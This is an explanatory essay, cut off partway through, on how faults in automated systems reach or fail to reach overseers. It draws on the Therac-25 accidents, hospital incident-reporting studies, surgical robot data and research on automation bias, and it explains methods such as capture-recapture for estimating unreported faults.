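# Whether People Disclose Faults in the Autonomous Systems They Maintain, and How Oversight Depends on It

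## What it means to disclose a fault to an overseer

Disclosing a fault means telling somebody with authority over an automated system that it has misbehaved, in enough detail for them to act. The overseer may be a manager, a company's safety board or a government regulator. Few overseers watch the system at work, so they learn of most faults from the people who operate, repair, test or build it. Those people may have reasons to keep quiet, or may not understand what they have seen. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have well-established systems for collecting such reports, while those for AI are new.

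Much of what can go wrong in disclosing a fault to an overseer went wrong with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and for the first ten months of that period the US regulator did not have a full list of the overdoses that had occurred so far.

### The Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Clinics in the United States and Canada ran eleven of them. An older model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when the settings were wrong. On the Therac-25, AECL left much of that work to software. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits,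 letters and regulators' files. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so outsiders know only part of what happened inside AECL.

The operator sat at a terminal outside a shielded treatment room. When the machine detected a problem, it went into either "treatment suspend", which forced a complete reset, or "treatment pause", which let the operator carry on by pressing one key, P, up to five times. Often the only explanation on the screen was the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not mention these numbers, and the maintenance manual listed them without saying what they meant. According to a regulator's memorandum quoted in *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the investigation, nothing in either manual suggested that a malfunction could endanger a patient.

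A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the malfunction messages, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible because the machine had "so many safety mechanisms". It is hard to blame her, since long experience of harmless pauses seems like decent evidence that a pause is harmless.

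The dose readings were also too low, which made them falsely reassuring. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine shut down after five seconds and the display read "no dose". The operator pressed P repeatedly, with the same result, until the machine suspended itself. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with around 200 in a normal single treatment. In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and 6 units of radiation delivered out of the 202 requested. The beam was so concentrated that it had saturated the chambers that measured it, causing them to give a low reading. The operator pressed P. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she found out that something was wrong when the patient pounded on the door.

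Several hospitals took their suspicions to the manufacturer, AECL. After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985, the hospital physicist Tim Still, by his own account, telephoned AECL to ask whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it out first. Engineers called back three days later and said it could not. The Hamilton clinic reported an apparent radiation injury. AECL sent an engineer, could not reproduce the malfunction, and blamed a faulty switch that sensed the position of the machine's turntable. It changed the switch arrangement and told hospitals that the change had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude". AECL wrote to four American users about the problem without mentioning that anyone had been hurt.

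In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff ruled out chemotherapy as the cause and x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They wrote to AECL on 31 January 1986. AECL replied on 24 February with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the burn, and added that there had apparently been no similar damage to other patients. The hospital classified the injury as "cause unknown".

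At Tyler, AECL's engineers again said that an overdose was impossible. The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, says they also told him that the company knew of no other overexposures. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it overdosed a second man, who died on 1 May. This time Hager took the machine out of use and worked with the operator to reconstruct what she had typed. They discovered that Malfunction 54 appeared when somebody edited the prescription quickly, as any practised typist would. AECL could not reproduce the error until Hager explained that the edits had to be made quickly.

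The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, learned in 1985 of a problem at Hamilton and audited the switch changes. It did not hear about Marietta until after the Tyler accidents. It first learned of the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department, and AECL's own account arrived when the FDA's inquiry was well under way. Leveson and Turner leave open whether the regulators knew of the first Yakima injury at the time. Until 1990, the reporting rules bound only manufacturers and importers, so a hospital that suspected its machine had burned a patient had no legal duty to tell anyone.

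### The two steps

Two disclosures must happen before an outside overseer can use knowledge of a fault. A person who has seen the fault must tell the organisation responsible for the system, and that organisation must tell the regulator or another outside body with authority over it. In the Therac-25 case, there were two organisations between the person who saw the fault and the regulator, the clinic and the manufacturer, so the information could be lost at one more point.

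The individuals did fairly well at reporting problems. After the second Tyler accident the operator went straight to Hager, and Hager, Still and the Yakima staff all contacted AECL. Most of the information was lost after that. Each clinic knew about its own injury and only AECL was in a position to compare the cases, but comments by FDA investigators suggest it had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents. So someone in an organisation can read about a fault and the organisation can still be unable to pass that knowledge on.

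This probably mattered. AECL had modified the Yakima machine in September 1985, three months before the striped burn. Together with the earlier accident at Hamilton, a burn from a repaired machine was evidence that the repair had not fixed the cause, and AECL knew about both seven weeks before the first overdose at Tyler. It is less certain that a regulator would have drawn this inference, because the Yakima burn was fairly mild and the hospital itself did not believe an overdose had occurred.

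Even a completed disclosure does not guarantee action. Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau knew about the Therac-25 accident in Hamilton, analysed the machine, and asked AECL for changes in November 1985, including that dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment instead of pausing it. AECL cut the number of permitted retries from five to three, but the bureau's requests were still pending when the Tyler accidents happened.

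### Fault, incident, near miss

A fault is any behaviour of an automated system that departs from what its designers or operators intended, whether or not harm follows. An incident is an event that caused harm or could have caused it, and a near miss is an incident that caused no harm. The last two definitions come from *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviews reporting in nine safety-critical industries for lessons about AI. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident and offer theirs as a working definition.

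Faults and incidents overlap but are not the same. If a chatbot does exactly what its designers intended and this helps a fraudster, that is an incident without a fault. A fault can also exist in a machine for years without hurting anyone. The Therac-20, for example, contained the same editing error that killed the two men at Tyler. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using the machine. He connected this with the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription only after he heard about Tyler. He told the FDA, which warned other users.

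It's debatable whether the Therac-20's blown fuses were near misses, since its protective circuits kept the beam off and no patient was in danger. But they were very valuable evidence about the Therac-25, which had the same error and lacked those circuits.

Near misses are also far more common than injuries. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They cite a separate estimate that near misses may outnumber harmful events by up to 300 to one. The hospital study covers only reported incidents, so the true proportions could be quite different.

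A maintainer is anyone who operates, repairs, tests or develops the system and so may learn of a fault first. This definition is broader than everyday usage and includes both the Tyler operator and AECL's programmer. An overseer is a person or body with authority to correct, restrict or stop the system, whether inside or outside the organisation that runs it. One person can be both. Hager, for example, tested the machine and had the authority to switch it off. AECL was in a similar position, since clinics reported their suspicions to it and it owed reports to the FDA.

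Under these definitions, disclosure requires more than contact. Still's telephone call may not have qualified. AECL later described it to the FDA as "some rather odd questions" and maintained that nobody had reported the accident to it before a lawsuit arrived in March 1986, although according to Still, the company received official notice of the suit in November 1985. AECL's letter to its customers of 15 April 1986 more clearly fell short, because it told them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the contacts open without saying what was wrong with the machine or what it might do to a patient. The FDA objected to these omissions and made the company write again.

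### Four kinds of silence

When no report arrives, any of four things may have happened, and from the overseer's desk they look much alike.

The maintainer may not have noticed the fault. In the first minutes at Tyler, the operator had no picture or sound and her display showed an underdose, so she could see nothing to report as an overdose.

A maintainer may also notice something without recognising it as a fault. This explains much of what happened with the Therac-25. Operators saw the malfunction messages and took them for quirks. The Marietta patient told the technician that the treatment had burned her, and the technician replied that this was not possible. Her oncologist at first attributed the reddening to her disease or to a normal reaction to treatment. The director of radiation oncology there later explained that the staff had never seen an overtreatment of that size, so they had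 nothing to compare it with.

Choosing not to report a fault requires knowing about it, which makes the choice hard to prove. The closest example here is AECL's handling of the Marietta accident. Leveson and Turner conclude that some of the company's administrators must have known of the accident once the patient had sued in November 1985. AECL, which did have a legal duty to report serious injuries, neither investigated at that point nor told the FDA. Even this case resembles the previous kind of silence, because a company convinced that its machine cannot overdose anyone may think the patient's claim is false and see no injury to report. Individuals often have more personal motives. Wei and Heim name fear of being identified, and of possible reprisals, as a primary reason people do not report.

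Finally, someone may speak but misdescribe the fault. Seven months after the Hamilton accident, AECL wrote to Yakima denying any similar damage to other patients. Concealment means *knowingly* withholding or misdescribing a fault, and the support supervisor who signed the letter may not have known about Hamilton. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation at Tyler, where by Hager's account the quality assurance manager was among those who said there had been no other cases, but the surviving documents don't settle it. The effect on the listener was the same either way. The Yakima physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed there was an overdose because of the safety devices AECL had added and the "five orders of magnitude" improvement in safety it claimed for them. The staff had noticed the burn and asked the right question, but AECL's confident wrong answer kept them from recognising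 the fault.

Failing to recognize a fault and choosing not to report it call for largely different remedies. A legal duty to report does not help an operator who cannot tell that there is a fault because the screen reads "no dose". If a company knows about a fault but is reluctant to tell its regulator, a clearer screen will not change that.

### Ways of reporting

Reporting systems differ in whether the law compels anyone to use them, and in who gets to know the reporter's name.

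Mandatory reporting requires certain parties, usually companies, to tell a government body about events above a set threshold, most often deaths and serious injuries. That body is usually a regulator and may act against the party that reports, so mandatory reporting holds organisations to account as well as informing the government.

Voluntary reporting lets the person or company that knows about a problem decide whether to report it. It can pick up near misses and small faults that fall below any legal threshold for reporting, provided that people expect a report to do some good and don't expect to be punished for it.

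In anonymous reporting, only the reporter knows who made the report. This protects people who fear reprisal, but investigators may be unable to ask the reporter exactly what happened.

In confidential reporting, the body that receives a report knows the reporter's name but keeps it from others, such as the reporter's employer. Investigators can then ask the reporter further questions, but the reporter has to trust the body to keep the name secret.

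None of these alone would have been enough for the Therac-25. The United States already had a mandatory reporting rule for manufacturers, but it did not catch the Marietta accident. In 1989 the head of the GAO, Congress's audit office, testified that the incident-reporting rules worked poorly. The office estimated that the FDA knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals.

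At the end of March 1986, an FDA official relying only on the manufacturer's reports would have read about a suspect switch, since corrected, at a clinic in Canada. By then the machine had overdosed four people. The reports were equally consistent with a single defect that had been fixed and with a dangerous machine whose other victims had gone unreported at one step or the other. Because losses at successive steps multiply, few cases may reach the regulator even if only a moderate share is lost at each step. A regulator of AI developers is in the same position when a laboratory's engineers see an agent overstep its limits and have to decide whom to tell.

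An overseer needs to decide how much to conclude from the fault reports that arrive and how to encourage more of them. Anything that makes people more willing to report also changes what the overseer can conclude from the number of reports. If that number doubles after a new reporting scheme begins, the machine may have become worse, or it may be unchanged and the staff more candid.

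## How to estimate the faults an overseer is not told about

An overseer with 17 fault reports cannot tell how many faults there were without knowing the reporting probability, which is the share of faults reported to the overseer. The 17 reports would imply about 100 faults if that probability were 17%, but 20 if it were 85%.

### The reporting chain

A fault has to get through four steps to reach an outside overseer. A maintainer has to notice that something happened, recognise it as a fault, and report it to the organisation responsible. Then the organisation has to pass the report on. Take an invented fleet of hospital delivery robots. Staff notice 80% of faults, recognise half of what they notice, and report 60% of what they recognise, and the company passes 70% of the reports to the regulator. The reporting probability is then

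0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.168

so the regulator hears of about 17% of the faults, although none of the four figures looks scandalous.

Each figure is a share of the faults that passed the previous step. The 0.6, for example, is the share of recognised faults that people report. If all four figures come from following the same set of faults, their product is exact. Multiplying figures from separate studies is riskier, because the faults that pass one step are not typical of faults in general. A fault that is easy to notice is probably also easier to recognise.

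The product also limits what any single reform can do. If the staff reported every fault they recognised, the 0.6 would become 1 and the regulator would hear of 28%. If they instead recognised every fault but were no more candid than before, it would hear of 34%.

### What silence proves

If the robots run for 1,000 hours and the regulator receives no reports, that is some evidence that they work well, and the regulator can calculate how strong the evidence is.

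Let λ be the average number of faults per hour, T the number of hours and p the reporting probability. If faults occur independently and at a constant rate, the number of faults in T hours follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of unconnected events, with mean λT. If each fault also has the same independent chance p of reaching the regulator, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution with the smaller mean pλT. The chance of receiving no reports is then

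P(0) = e^(−pλT)

This chance falls as the fault rate rises. The 95% upper bound is the fault rate at which silence would have had only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−pλT) equal to 0.05 gives pλT = −ln(0.05), which is about 3, and therefore

λ = 3 / (pT)

The bound is 3 faults per 1,000 hours if people report every fault (p = 1), and about 18 per 1,000 hours if they report 17%. The true rate may be far below 18, or even zero, but the lack of reports does not rule out any rate below 18. With 17% reporting, the regulator would need nearly 6,000 hours without a report to lower the bound to 3 per 1,000 hours.

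The assumptions are fairly strong. A software update can change the fault rate overnight, so hours logged before it may be poor evidence about the rate afterward. Software faults also tend to cluster. The Therac-25's editing error, for example, depended on which operator was typing. Clustering makes long stretches without faults more common at any given average rate, so the real bound is higher than the formula gives.

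The assumption that p is known is probably the most dangerous. If there is a 10% chance that the channel is dead, perhaps because a manager throws every report away, then the chance of receiving no reports is at least 10%, however often the robots fail. Because that chance can't fall to 5%, there is no 95% upper bound on the fault rate, no matter how long the overseer waits.

A circumcision programme in Zimbabwe shows why a clean record needs checking. *Trust but verify* compared the programme's routine records of complications at six sites with the complications found when reviewers followed patients alongside the staff. Only one site's figures agreed across all its forms, and it had reported no complications in three months. The reviewers found a higher rate of complications than the programme's database showed. Applied to three years of earlier operations at the six sites, that higher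 rate implied about 3,400 missed complications (95% confidence interval roughly 1,500 to 8,100).

### Measuring the reporting probability

To measure p, an overseer needs to know about some faults from a source other than the reports.

Existing records are one such source. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) used 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals. Nurses and doctors had already reviewed the records and found 498 adverse events, meaning injuries caused by care rather than disease. The researchers searched for these events in each hospital's incident reports, informal and formal complaints, and legal claims. Only 18 of the 498 events (3.6%) appeared in any of them, and staff had reported 10.

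Staff at these hospitals filed more than 5,500 usable incident reports in the same year, but nearly all of these concerned other matters, often departures from procedure. A reporting system can therefore receive many reports and miss most injuries. The exact percentage doesn't apply to hospitals in general, because the sample deliberately included many patients who had died and the researchers could not match reports that lacked a patient's identity.

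Record review also misses some events, because the same staff who might have reported an event write the records. An event that nobody wrote down appears in neither the reports nor the records, so the measured reporting probability is too high.

Planted test faults avoid that problem because the overseer knows how many there were. The regulator of the delivery robots might arrange for 50 harmless misbehaviours over several months, such as a robot stopping at the wrong ward, without telling the staff which events are tests. If the regulator receives reports of 9 of the 50, the estimated reporting probability is 18%. With so few tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 31%. Tracing the 50 faults through each reporting step can also show where reporting fails. If staff logged 30 of the faults and the company forwarded 9 of those reports, the company is the larger problem, because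 it passed on 30% of what it received while staff reported 60% of the faults.

Planted faults have to resemble real ones, and staff who learn that tests are under way may report more than usual. Nobody on the staff caused a planted fault, so reporting it takes only a few minutes and embarrasses no one. The result is therefore weak evidence of how staff treat faults that reflect badly on them.

### Comparing two lists

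The third method needs two incomplete lists of the same faults, compiled independently. Suppose the staff reported 40 faults in a year, an engineer found 60 in the robots' logs, and 12 are on both lists.

Of the 60 faults in the logs, the staff reported 12, or 20%. If the logged faults are a fair sample of all faults, then the staff reported 20% of all faults too. Their 40 reports are therefore 20% of the total, and the total is 200. In general the estimate is

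N = (first list × second list) / overlap = (40 × 60) / 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 88 different faults, which leaves about 112 on neither list. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals by catching, marking and releasing them.

With only 12 matches, the estimate is rough. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which compares two sources of case data, uses Chapman's version of the method to correct for small samples. This version adds one to each of the three counts, does the same calculation, and subtracts one from the result. For the robots, it gives about 191 faults, with a 95% confidence interval from about 118 to 265. So the staff may have reported between 15% and 34% of the faults.

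Medical researchers have applied the method to side effects of drugs. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency* estimates that France's national database of reported side effects held 6.1% of the cases of kidney injury caused by drugs, while a group of patients whom researchers had examined specifically for such injuries accounted for 75%.

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* lists the conditions for using the method. Both sources must define a case in the same way and cover the same place and period, no cases may enter or leave the population, the matches must be correct, and the sources must be independent. Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If staff don't report faults they know the log has recorded, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. Missed matches have the same effect. If the engineer had matched only 6 of the 12 shared faults, the estimate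 would have doubled to 400.

The opposite error, an estimate that is too low, is more worrying for an overseer. It occurs when some faults are hard to detect by any means. Suppose that besides the 200 faults there are 100 in which a robot delivers the right box with the wrong medicine inside. The log records a normal delivery, and the staff see nothing odd. None of the 100 can appear on either list, so the counts are still 40, 60 and 12, and the estimate is still 200. The true total is 300, so the staff have reported 13% of the faults instead of 20%.

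Faults that are merely harder to detect cause a milder form of the same problem. When a robot crashes into a wall, the log records it and staff report it by phone. Conspicuous faults like this increase the overlap between the two lists, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. When the same faults tend to escape both lists, 200 should be read as a minimum.

### The Inspector General's hospital studies

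The Office of Inspector General, the watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), has twice reviewed patient records to check what hospitals know about the harm they do. Its report *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) started with a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008, all on Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly covers older Americans. Doctors read the files that an initial screening had flagged and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The office then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured these events.

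All 189 hospitals that replied had a general reporting system, but these systems had captured only 40 of the 293 events the hospitals answered for, an estimated 14% (95% confidence interval 10% to 18%). Even among the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability, the systems had captured only 2.

The office also asked why the other events were missing, and administrators answered on behalf of the staff. For 62% of all events, they said that staff had probably not seen the event as something to report.

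| Why staff did not see the event as reportable | Share of all events |
|---|---|
| No visible error had caused it | 12% |
| It was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| It did little harm, or staff had put the harm right | 11% |
| The hospital's mandatory list did not include it | 9% |
| It happens often in hospitals | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared after discharge | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
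| Administrators gave no reason | 2% |

A further 25% of events were of a type that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. Administrators suspected that staff lacked time or assumed a colleague would report the event.

These answers allow a rough reconstruction of the chain. Staff reported 14% of events and, in the administrators' view, should have recognised another 25%. About 38% of events (the parts don't add exactly because of rounding) therefore passed the first two steps, noticing and recognising, and staff reported a little over a third of those. Even if staff had reported every event of the kinds they commonly report, the systems would have missed more than 60%.

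This split may be unreliable, because the administrators were guessing what other people had thought two years earlier, and it is more comfortable for a hospital to say that those people didn't realise than that they kept quiet. The 14% total may also be too low. The office acknowledges that hospitals may have lost old reports or withheld them for fear of liability.

RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?* objects that most of what the Inspector General calls harm is well-known side effects of treatment. That is a fair objection to applying the figure to faults, since a patient can react badly to the right drug at the right dose. But a hospital that never records expected side effects cannot notice when they become more frequent than expected.

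The HHS Office of Inspector General's 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, repeated the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals supplied information on 266 harm events. Their systems had captured 94 of these events (about 35%) and missed 49%. The office could not tell whether the other 16% had been captured.

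The increase from 14% to at least 35% doesn't show whether staff had become more willing to report, because the two studies counted different things. The second included events captured by any surveillance system as well as by incident reports, and most of the events it captured came from reviews of medical records and live patient monitoring.

The reasons for missing events had changed little. Staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, in Becker's Hospital Review, adds that 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease, and that hospitals conceded they should have captured 8%. Several hospitals required staff to report only events that led to serious injury or death.

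A companion memorandum, HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, measured the final step in the chain, reporting to an outside authority. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and they reported 5. One third is a poor result, though with 15 cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%.

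Hospital inspectors have mostly not measured any of this. The private bodies that accredit most US hospitals told the HHS Office of Inspector General for the 2012 study that their inspectors would not examine how a hospital detects events unless evidence of a problem emerged. A detection system that misses most events will produce little such evidence. In 2025 the office recommended that the federal agency in charge of Medicare require inspectors to prioritize the rule on tracking harm. The agency neither agreed nor disagreed, and the office closed the recommendation that November with no action taken.

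### Surgical robots

The hospital studies cover harm of every kind. There is less evidence on machines, and much of it concerns robots that a surgeon steers from a console. US hospitals and manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries involving these robots to the FDA, which keeps the reports in a public database.

Cooper and colleagues (2013) checked that database against court records and news coverage. According to HospiMedica's *Robotic Surgery Complications Extensively Underreported* (2013), they found 245 reported complications between January 2000 and August 2012, including 71 deaths, out of more than a million operations. They also found eight cases in the courts and the press that had been reported to the FDA late or not at all. Five had still not been reported after an average of 4.1 years. The other three were reported almost two years after the event on average, compared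 with a median of 30 days for the whole database.

The eight cases prove that some reports go missing, but estimating the probability of reporting would also require the number of court and press cases that were properly reported to the FDA. The eight are disturbing because they were public. A complication that ends in a lawsuit is among the hardest to overlook, and the study could not have included complications that never reached a lawyer or a journalist.

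In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) collected 10,624 reports from the same database for 2000 to 2013 and found 0.46 reported malfunctions per 100 operations. Individual hospitals that had published their own experience averaged 3 per 100. If those hospitals were typical, about one malfunction in six reached the database. But a hospital that studies its robot's failures may count trivial ones, or may have had more failures than most.

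The study also shows how a change in the reporting probability could look like a change in the number of faults. Yearly reports grew about 32-fold after 2006, while operations grew tenfold. Reports of broken instruments rose suddenly from the middle of 2012. The manufacturer had changed its reporting practice that year, and in early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about the robots' safety. Either could explain the rise even if no more instruments broke. Injuries and deaths per operation stayed fairly level.

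### When some faults are likelier to go unreported

The value of p varies by kind of fault, although we have so far used one number for all faults. In the Inspector General's 2012 sample, the hospitals had captured all 5 falls that injured a patient but none of the 24 cases in which staff gave a patient too much intravenous fluid. Anyone reading the incident reports would have concluded that falls were a problem and fluids were not, although fluid overload was nearly five times as common. Administrators worried that underreporting draws money towards sudden, visible events such as falls and away from slow ones such as blood clots.

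That gap probably exists because a fall is easier to recognize than fluid that builds up over hours. Embarrassment can produce the same kind of gap, because people have more reason to keep quiet about a fault that exposes their own mistake. Alemzadeh and colleagues note that events caused by human error are less likely to reach the FDA's database, though this may be partly because the database is for devices.

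Suppose the delivery robots have 40 battery failures in a year, and staff report half of them. The robots also have 100 collisions caused by staff switching off a sensor to save time, and staff report a tenth of these.

| | True number | Share reported | Reports | Estimate at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery failures | 40 | 50% | 20 | 93 |
| Collisions with the sensor off | 100 | 10% | 10 | 47 |
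| Total | 140 | 21% | 30 | 140 |

Battery failures appear twice as common as collisions in the reports, but collisions are actually two and a half times as common. An overseer who has correctly measured the average reporting probability, at 21%, can scale the 30 reports up to the right total of 140. But scaling both rows by the same factor still ranks battery failures above collisions, so the company would buy new batteries and the staff would keep disabling the sensor.

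Statistical corrections for underreporting usually assume that reported events resemble unreported ones, which is not true here. An appendix to an earlier version of the robotic surgery study, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015), says that its estimates hold only under this assumption. It also gives crimes that carry shame as a standard example of undercounting.

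Comparisons between organisations have the same problem. Amy Edmondson found that better hospital teams report more errors, so a regulator who ranks hospitals or companies by their number of reports may put the most candid ones at the bottom.

In principle, an overseer can correct for this by estimating p separately for each kind of fault, either by planting some tests of every kind or by comparing the two lists kind by kind. This takes far more data than estimating a single average. Twelve matched faults divided among six kinds leave about two per kind, and an estimate based on two matches is almost worthless. An overseer with a small fleet may therefore have good reason to distrust the ranking the reports suggest but be unable to work out the correct one.

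## Why operators and technicians report a fault or stay silent

Many faults go unreported because nobody noticed or recognised them, so a missing report doesn't always mean that a maintainer chose to stay silent.

### Noticing

People tend to watch a machine less closely when it usually works, which researchers call complacency. Automation bias is the closely related tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, sometimes despite contradictory evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two kinds of error that result: omission, when a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and commission, when a person follows the system's wrong advice.

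In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced when something needed attention and recommended what to do. The gauges were always right. The aid was very reliable, but on six occasions it failed to announce an event that the gauges showed. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

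The students weren't pilots and nobody could get hurt, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real work. But even people who know a system well can stop monitoring it. In 2016 Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot driving software and admitted in an email that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

Staff who rely on a machine's alerts will tend to miss the same faults that are not recorded in its logs, so comparing their reports with the logs is less useful.

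### Recognising

A maintainer may have good reason to think a warning means nothing. Sendelbach and Funk, in *Alarm Fatigue* (2013), cite research that found 72% to 99% of clinical alarms were false. At the upper end of that range, a nurse who ignores an alarm is right 99 times out of 100. The Therac-25 operators who pressed P to continue had also learned from experience that their machine's warnings usually meant nothing.

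Operators can come to treat a robot's odd behaviour as routine. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they steer towards suspected explosives. One soldier described robots that would drive out normally and then start spinning in circles. When Carpenter asked if he knew why, he said no and added, "It just happens to robots occasionally." Several others had improvised repairs in the field, such as taping a tool to the robot's claw.

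A quick repair removes the most obvious reason to report a fault. Anita Tucker, a researcher in operations management, watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals recommended for the quality of their nursing. Each nurse encountered about one failure an hour, most often a missing supply, drug or piece of information. The nurses worked around 93% of these failures and reported the other 7% to somebody who might be able to deal with the cause, a group in which Tucker included anyone even remotely in a position to help. These were mostly not machine faults, but a technician who restarts a frozen robot several times a day is in much the same position.

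A maintainer who is sure that something went wrong may still not know whether the machine caused it. Carpenter's interviewees often described the robot as an extension of themselves, and some claimed to recognise a colleague by the way a robot moved. One said that a robot is no good if its operator is no good. That view is reasonable for a machine steered by remote control, but an operator who holds it may mistake a fault in the robot for clumsy driving.

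Office workers may also stay silent about an AI tool's errors when they failed to catch them. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey covering 47 countries, found that 56% of employees who use AI at work had made mistakes because of it, and that 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it. If an employee pastes a figure that a chatbot invented into a client's report, reporting the error means admitting that she didn't check it.

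An operator or technician might also expect to take all of the blame for a failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human absorbs the moral and legal blame for a failure, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the technology. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where the operators took much of the blame even though a control room light had suggested that a stuck-open valve was closed.

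Kahn and colleagues recount a larger example from the British Post Office, where faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches. Those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software was wrong. In such an organisation, anyone who reports an unexplained shortfall provides evidence that can be used against them.

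It's less clear how much the moral crumple zone reduces reporting. An operator who expects blame has a reason to hide the event, but also a reason to report that the machine malfunctioned before anyone else describes what happened. Elish works from case histories, which don't measure either effect. Kahn and colleagues also note that with partly automated cars, blame often falls on the software rather than the human.

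### The chemical-plant diaries

People may leave their own errors out of reports even when they have little reason to fear blame. A chemical plant in the Netherlands had run a near-miss reporting system for about seven years, and people there could report without being punished. Its 200 employees, together with contract workers, filed about two reports a day. But *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (van der Schaaf and Kanse, 2004) found that very few of the 50 reports it examined mentioned errors that the reporters had made themselves. Fear of blame, the obvious explanation for silence, does not easily account for this, because all 50 events had ended in a successful recovery and there was little to punish.

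Van der Schaaf and Kanse asked managers, safety staff and operators why operators might not report their own errors. Most thought that operators might be afraid or ashamed to do so. They drew up six categories of reasons for not reporting: fear or shame, no lessons to learn, an event unsuited to the reporting system, a full recovery, no remaining consequences, and other reasons.

They then asked everyone on one of the plant's five shifts to keep a confidential diary for 15 working days, and 21 of the 24 operators did so. Whenever an operator realised that he had corrected an error of his own, he filled in a short form describing the error, what it could have led to, who discovered it and how, what he did about it, and what consequences remained. Finally, he noted whether he would have reported such an incident to the existing system (yes, no or maybe) and explained why in his own words, since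 the form offered no list of reasons.

The operators recorded 33 corrected errors and said they would have reported 3 of them. They gave no reason for 5 of the other 30, and the remaining 25 forms contained 32 reasons. Two people independently sorted these reasons into the six categories, agreeing on 28 before they settled the rest. None of the 32 was fear or shame. The operators wrote that a confusing situation was already well known, that the system wasn't meant for this kind of event, that the mistake had had no consequences, or that they had both made and corrected it themselves, and one said they had been too busy.

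On average, the operators judged that the errors could have had consequences as serious as those of the incidents people normally reported, but the errors did less actual harm. At most 5 of the 33 caused any delay, lost production or repair cost, and all of these were minor. Of the 50 events in the plant's own system, 20 had led to repair costs, and in 14 the hazard had lasted for a significant time before the final correction. A safety department wants to know what an event could have led to, but the operators seem to have judged events by their actual consequences.

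Operators who were ashamed of their errors might have written that they had no consequences, or left the worst ones out of the diary. I doubt that this explains the whole result, since the operators described 33 mistakes to a researcher. The study covers one shift at an unusually open plant, so it cannot rule out that fear matters elsewhere. Even so, it shows that a plant can remove the punishment and still receive few reports of the errors people catch in time. The hospital administrators described something similar when they told the US Inspector General that staff had mostly not seen an event as reportable.

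### Managers and psychological safety

In many workplaces people do have something to fear, and how much may depend on their immediate manager. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. She found the opposite, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a detailed summary of her 1996 paper.

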